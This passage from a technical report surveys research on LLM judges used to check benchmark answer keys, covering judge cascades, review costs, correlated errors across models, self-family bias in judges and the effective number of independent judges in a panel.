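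Sometimes more opinions won't help, because specialists really do disagree. *Decomposing LLM-Judge Uncertainty to Target Expert Labels* (Lail, 2026) separates such disagreement from ignorance about what specialists think. Suppose an AI judge predicts that 80% of experts would accept an output, and its past record gives the prediction the weight of about five expert votes, four for and one against. If ten experts then vote eight to two, the total becomes twelve to three. The estimate is still 80%, but its standard deviation has fallen from 16 percentage points to 10. A rule that looks only at how evenly the estimate is split would rank the output the same before and after, although another vote would now reduce the uncertainty much less.

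Lail tested this on 3,113 pairs of sentences. A hundred people had judged whether the first sentence of each pair implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. Lail gave the method zero to ten of those votes per pair and let it collect more for a tenth of the pairs. Choosing the pairs whose estimates rested on the least information removed 83% more error than choosing those with the most evenly split estimates. But choosing the pairs with the fewest votes did about as well, so a team can start with that rule, without a model.

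Asking an AI judge how sure it was did not help. In another of Lail's experiments, a judge had to predict rolls of weighted dice. Its stated confidence averaged 91 out of 100 when it knew nothing about the die, and 15 when it had a description that let it predict the results almost perfectly.

Confidence can be more useful when it comes from the probabilities a model gives to each option. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026) reports what happened when two fast, cheap AI judges, Jev and pplx-decider, passed their least confident verdicts to Claude Opus, a stronger model.

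| Benchmark | First judge | Verdicts passed on | Accuracy | Opus alone | Cost compared with Opus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLMBar | Jev | 10% | 90.7% | 91.7% | 15% |
| LLMBar | pplx-decider | 17% | 91.7% | 91.7% | 21% |
| JudgeBench | Jev | 60% | 92.3% | 94.4% | – |
| JudgeBench | pplx-decider | 41% | 91.5% | 94.4% | – |

On LLMBar, this kept nearly all of Opus's accuracy for about a fifth of the price or less. On JudgeBench, which was harder, Jev passed 60% of the verdicts on to Opus and the error rate was still 7.7%, against 5.6% for Opus alone. Kev-4B, a weaker first judge, had to pass on 80% of LLMBar to come within a percentage point of Opus's accuracy. The savings would be different with human specialists in place of Opus, because they cost far more than either model and may be more accurate.

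*JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026) points out that, if we know what a wrong verdict costs, the cut-off follows from that and the price of a review. A review is worth paying for when

$$(q_{\text{now}} - q_{\text{specialist}}) \times \text{cost of a wrong verdict} > \text{cost of the review}$$

where the two q's are the chances that the present verdict and the specialist's verdict are wrong. At the rate GPQA's writers paid, 15 minutes of a specialist's time costs about $25. If a wrong verdict costs $200 and the specialist is wrong 10% of the time, the review pays when the present verdict has more than a 22.5% chance of being wrong. If a wrong verdict costs $2,000, the cut-off falls to about 11%.

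This calculation needs a realistic estimate of the chance of error, which is hardest to get when every grader is confident and wrong. *JEV-as-a-Judge* also notes that passing a verdict to a second judge can't correct an error that both judges make. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), other AI judges repeated Jev's wrong answer in 242 of 252 verdicts on a sample of its confident errors. A team should therefore also send specialists a random sample of the outputs on which all graders agreed. If the specialists find no errors in 100 of these, the true error rate among all unanimous outputs is probably below 3%.

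## AI judges that make the same mistakes

Adding another AI model to a panel costs far less than hiring another specialist, but whether it helps settle a disputed key depends on how different the models' mistakes are. If twenty models' answers contradict the key, there may be twenty separate reasons to doubt it, or just one error that all the models learned from similar training data.

### How often models choose the same wrong answer

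*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) takes models' answers from two public leaderboards that use versions of MMLU. For each pair of models, it counts how often the two chose the same wrong option on the questions that both got wrong.

| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer when both err | Rate for random wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
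| HELM | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

More accurate models agree more on their errors. In Kim and colleagues' regression for HELM, the agreement rate for an average pair from different companies is 60%. It rises to 74% if both models are one standard deviation more accurate than average and falls to 52% if both are one standard deviation less accurate. Coming from the same company adds only two percentage points. One model from Google and one from the company Writer both missed about 22% of the questions and chose the same wrong option on 99.87% of those, although the researchers knew of no public connection between them.

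These figures don't show that models share more misconceptions than people do. On Sadler's question about night and day, two randomly chosen students who both missed it would have given the same wrong answer about 64% of the time, because so many students chose the orbit answer. Sadler picked wrong options for their appeal, so a fair comparison would need people to answer the MMLU questions.

Wrong keys also inflate the rate. If a key is wrong and two models both give the true answer, they are counted as sharing an error. Suppose 3% of the keys are wrong, every model knows the true answers to those questions, and all other errors are independent and spread evenly over three wrong options. Among the questions that both models are marked wrong on, two models that miss 30% of the correctly keyed questions will then give the same answer 50% of the time, and two that miss 10% will do so 84% of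 the time. Agreement rises with accuracy even though the models share no misconceptions. Wrong keys can't explain everything, since 22% of MMLU's keys are very unlikely to be wrong, but they may explain part of the trend.

The same problem affects the study's third data set, in which 20 models rated how well résumés matched job descriptions. The models' deviations from the researchers' ratings had a correlation that averaged about 0.65 across pairs of models from different companies. But any mistake in a researcher's rating appears in both models' deviations, which raises the correlation.

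### Judges that favour similar models

Two models that are each right 90% of the time will agree on most questions even if their mistakes have nothing in common. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, therefore proposed a measure of similarity, CAPA, that allows for accuracy:

$$\kappa_p = \frac{c_{obs} - c_{exp}}{1 - c_{exp}}, \qquad c_{exp} = \bar{p}_1\bar{p}_2 + \frac{(1-\bar{p}_1)(1-\bar{p}_2)}{m-1}$$

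Here $c_{obs}$ is the chance that the two models give the same answer, calculated from the probabilities each assigns to the options. The term $c_{exp}$ is the agreement expected from two unrelated models that spread their errors evenly over the wrong options. $\bar{p}_1$ and $\bar{p}_2$ are the average probabilities the models give to the key, and $m$ is the number of options.

Suppose two models agree on 80% of four-option questions. If each gives the keyed answer an average probability of 0.8, we would expect 65% agreement from accuracy alone, and CAPA is 0.42. If each gives it only 0.5, we would expect 33%, and CAPA is 0.70. Wrong keys therefore still affect CAPA, because they make the models look less accurate and their agreement more surprising.

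Goel and colleagues tested whether AI judges favour models similar to themselves. They had nine judges mark free-text answers to 8,707 MMLU-Pro questions without the answer key, and measured similarity separately, using multiple-choice versions of the same questions. Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model from the same family, as correct. It marked 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B as correct, even though Llama did better on the multiple-choice questions (51% against 41%).

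The judges' marks had an average correlation of 0.84 with how similar each model was to the judge. Some of this correlation is legitimate, because accurate models tend to resemble accurate judges and deserve higher marks. After the researchers controlled for accuracy, the correlation was between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) also found that judges from all four model families it tested favoured their own family.

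Shared errors can produce this bias even when the judge has no preference for a familiar style. A judge that relies on its own wrong answer will accept the same answer from another model and reject the right one. Kim and colleagues found that judges overrated models less accurate than themselves and underrated more accurate ones. This is a serious problem when looking for questions that most respondents get wrong, because a judge that shares the common mistake will mark down a new model that avoids it.

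Goel and colleagues also compared 130 models with others of similar accuracy from different developers. The more accurate models made more similar mistakes, which agrees with the HELM result.

### How many independent judges a panel contains

A formula from survey statistics converts correlated judges into an equivalent number of independent ones. If each judge's error has variance σ² and every pair of errors has correlation ρ, the average error of n judges has variance

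$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\bigl(1+(n-1)\rho\bigr)$$

For independent judges, the variance would be σ² divided by their number. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of judges:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

Nine judges whose errors have a pairwise correlation of ρ = 0.5 are equivalent to 9/(1 + 8 × 0.5), or 1.8, independent judges. Adding more judges never raises the effective number above 1/ρ, which is 2 in this example.

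| Judges | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.2 | ρ = 0.39 | ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.5 | 2.1 | 1.7 | 1.5 |
| 9 | 5.0 | 3.5 | 2.2 | 1.8 |
| 32 | 7.8 | 4.4 | 2.4 | 1.9 |
| Limit | 10 | 5 | 2.6 | 2 |

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured a correlation of 0.39 among nine models from seven families. The models classified 1,000 pairs of sentences by whether one followed from the other, and the answer key was the majority answer of 100 people. The panel was therefore equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges, and it matched the key only 0.2 percentage points more often than its best member did. Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, later tested 32 models on three such language tasks and found them equivalent to only 2.0 to 2.2 independent judges.

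The formula assumes that all judges have the same error variance and that every pair is equally correlated. In Kohli's panel, the correlations ranged from 0.16 to 0.60, but a calculation that doesn't assume equal correlations gave nearly the same result.

A more important limitation is that ρ is an average over all the items. Suppose nine judges share a misconception that makes them all wrong on a tenth of the outputs, and each errs independently on 10% of the rest. Their overall correlation is then 0.47 and their effective number is 1.9. But they are equivalent to a single wrong judge on the first group and are still nine independent judges on the rest, so an effective number of about two doesn't justify counting every verdict as two votes.

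Kohli's nine models were unanimous on 319 items, and they disagreed with the human majority on 29 of those (9.1%). If their errors had been independent, the rate would have been about 0.02%. The human majority may be wrong on some of the 29, although the majority of 100 people is a reasonable standard for how people understand ordinary sentences.

Other studies use a standard that doesn't depend on human opinion. *The Judge Knows When It Knows* (2026) had models predict the results of A/B tests, experiments in which a company tries two versions of something on its users. Judges with different models or prompts agreed with each other three to four times as strongly as with the actual results. Sixteen votes from one judge were worth about two independent votes.

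### When many models reject the key

Suppose seven models answer a question with two options, B and C. Five choose C, two choose B, and each model is right 70% of the time. If their errors are independent, C has a 93% chance of being right. If the five are near-copies that always answer alike, they count as one model against two, and B has a 70% chance of being right. In that case, if the five flagged an answer key of B as an error, the flag would represent only one independent opinion and would probably be wrong.

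The majority answer of a group of models can be less accurate than the answers of its best member. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that when models missed a question, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. The majority answer of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model scored 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4%, but this is partly luck, since one of 15 models will often guess correctly.

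In *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent*, Berriche, Shalby and colleagues (2026) ran ten models on 48,662 questions from eight cybersecurity benchmarks. They flagged a question when at least half of the models with a readable answer gave the same answer and that answer differed from the answer key. GPT-5.4 then checked 998 of the 1,140 flagged questions against official databases, technical standards and security advisories.

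| Result of the check | Questions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Key correct | 653 | 65.4% |
| Key wrong, models' answer correct | 238 | 23.8% |
| Both wrong | 16 | 1.6% |
| Uncertain | 91 | 9.1% |

Some of the wrong answer keys are obvious once flagged. One question asks for the total length of an internet packet with a 20-byte header and 32 bytes of data. The models answered 52 bytes, but the key was 60. Still, in about two thirds of the checked cases, the models had agreed on a wrong answer. GPT-5.4 was one of the ten models and had presumably given many of those answers itself, so consulting the sources seems to have led it to reject its own earlier answers. Two people reviewed 50 of its decisions and confirmed 46.

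This is far below the precision of 95% that Land and Bikel reported for their top 200 items, or the 84% that specialists confirmed on Truong and colleagues' best benchmark. The methods differ, since those studies ranked items by how the results varied with ability and counted only the most suspicious ones. But precision also depends on how often models share a mistake when the key is right. Suppose 2% of keys are wrong and most models reject 80% of those:

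| Sound questions on which most models share a wrong answer | Share of flagged keys that are wrong |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 94% |
| 1% | 62% |
| 5% | 25% |

So model panels can find many real errors on one benchmark and raise mostly false alarms on another, even if the models are equally good at spotting wrong keys on both. Adding models would push the figure in the first column towards zero if their errors were independent, but adding models that share the misconception doesn't change it. Such a panel also fails to flag a wrong key that contains the same misconception. Most of the strongest students probably shared the key's misconception in this way on the PSAT pyramid question.

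In *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs*, Degtiarev, Gromova and colleagues (2026) examined 1,500 questions about images. On 134 of them, every readable answer from three models was the same and contradicted the key. The researchers were suitably cautious and called these questions only "candidates" for review. When two of the models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 64% to 74% of the time, compared with 26% to 27% after the researchers shuffled the questions.

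Agreement is stronger evidence that an answer is correct when there are many possible wrong answers. In *LLMs as a Jury*, Liu (2026) had four models from different families solve problems separately. All four gave the same wrong answer on 6 of the 198 GPQA Diamond questions, but on none of 60 problems from a mathematics competition. Independent mistakes on a numerical problem can easily produce different numbers, though a shared convention can still lead every model to the same wrong one.

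Liu read the six GPQA cases and found that two were correct answers in a format that the grader rejected. Liu attributed the other four to shared conventions or assumptions. One of those four may not be a real error either, because the models gave an energy per mole and the key gave the same quantity per gram. The grader may have rejected many other correct answers, since it marked the panel's majority answer right on only 37% of the GPQA questions, while o1 had scored 78% in 2024.

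### Choosing dissimilar judges

Taking one judge from each company did not help in Kohli's test. Keeping only the best judge from each of the seven families lowered the effective number of judges from 2.2 to 1.9. The most strongly correlated pair in the panel was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which come from different companies. Asking the models to reason step by step made their errors more alike, raising the correlation from 0.39 to 0.46.

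Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, explain why less correlation may help only a little. If two judges wrongly accept false claims at rates $p_1$ and $p_2$, they both accept the same false claim with probability

$$p_1p_2 + \rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}$$

If two judges each err 10% of the time and their errors have a correlation of 0.36, both err together 4.2% of the time. Lowering the correlation to 0.26 reduces this to 3.3%, but so does cutting each judge's error rate to 8% instead. Tests on 15 models used two ways of reading the models' judgments from their internal activity. With one, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the rate of shared false acceptances fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With the other, that rate rose from 8.4% to 8.9%.

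Choosing judges by their measured errors works somewhat better than choosing them by company. Li and colleagues started with the five or seven most accurate of their 32 models and replaced at most two with less accurate but less similar ones. This raised the panel's accuracy by 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points and their measure of its diversity by 25% to 56%. They used the labels to choose among thousands of panels and measured accuracy on the same items, so part of the small accuracy gain may be luck.

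Weighting the judges' votes has not helped much either. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (2026) notes that weighted majority voting is the best rule if the judges' errors are independent given the right answer, and shows that it can fall short if they are not. On Kohli's main task, Dawid and Skene's method matched the key on 70.7% of items, compared with 72.0% for the plain majority. Weights that accounted for the correlations helped on one data set but did worse than the plain majority on another.

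None of these results shows that a more diverse panel finds more wrong human majorities. Kohli and Li and colleagues scored the language tasks against the human majority, so a judge that correctly rejected a wrong majority would have lost a point. Selecting judges by such a score can remove the ones an analyst needs. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) describes this problem in grading Thai bar examination essays. On one answer, two human examiners gave 7 and 8 points and a third gave 1, while three AI judges gave about 6. A judge that read the rules as the third examiner did would agree less with the examiners' average, so selecting by agreement would drop it. More capable models did not move closer to the third examiner's reading.

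A team could compare panels of AI judges on outputs with verified verdicts by counting how many wrong majority verdicts each panel flags and how many correct ones it flags by mistake.

Some shared errors can be detected without an answer key. Gorbett and colleagues give judges pairs of claims in which exactly one must be true, such as one claim that 61 is less than 72 and another that it is greater. If two judges each accept both claims, they must share an error. But a judge that is consistently wrong about a question passes this test, for example by accepting the claim that the PSAT solid has seven faces and rejecting its opposite.

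Gorbett and colleagues trained a detector for errors of this kind on the models' internal activity, using claims with known answers. Given one false and one true claim that both judges had accepted, the detector ranked the false one as more suspicious 82% of the time on familiar kinds of claims and about 65% of the time on data sets it had not seen in training. Guessing would give 50%.
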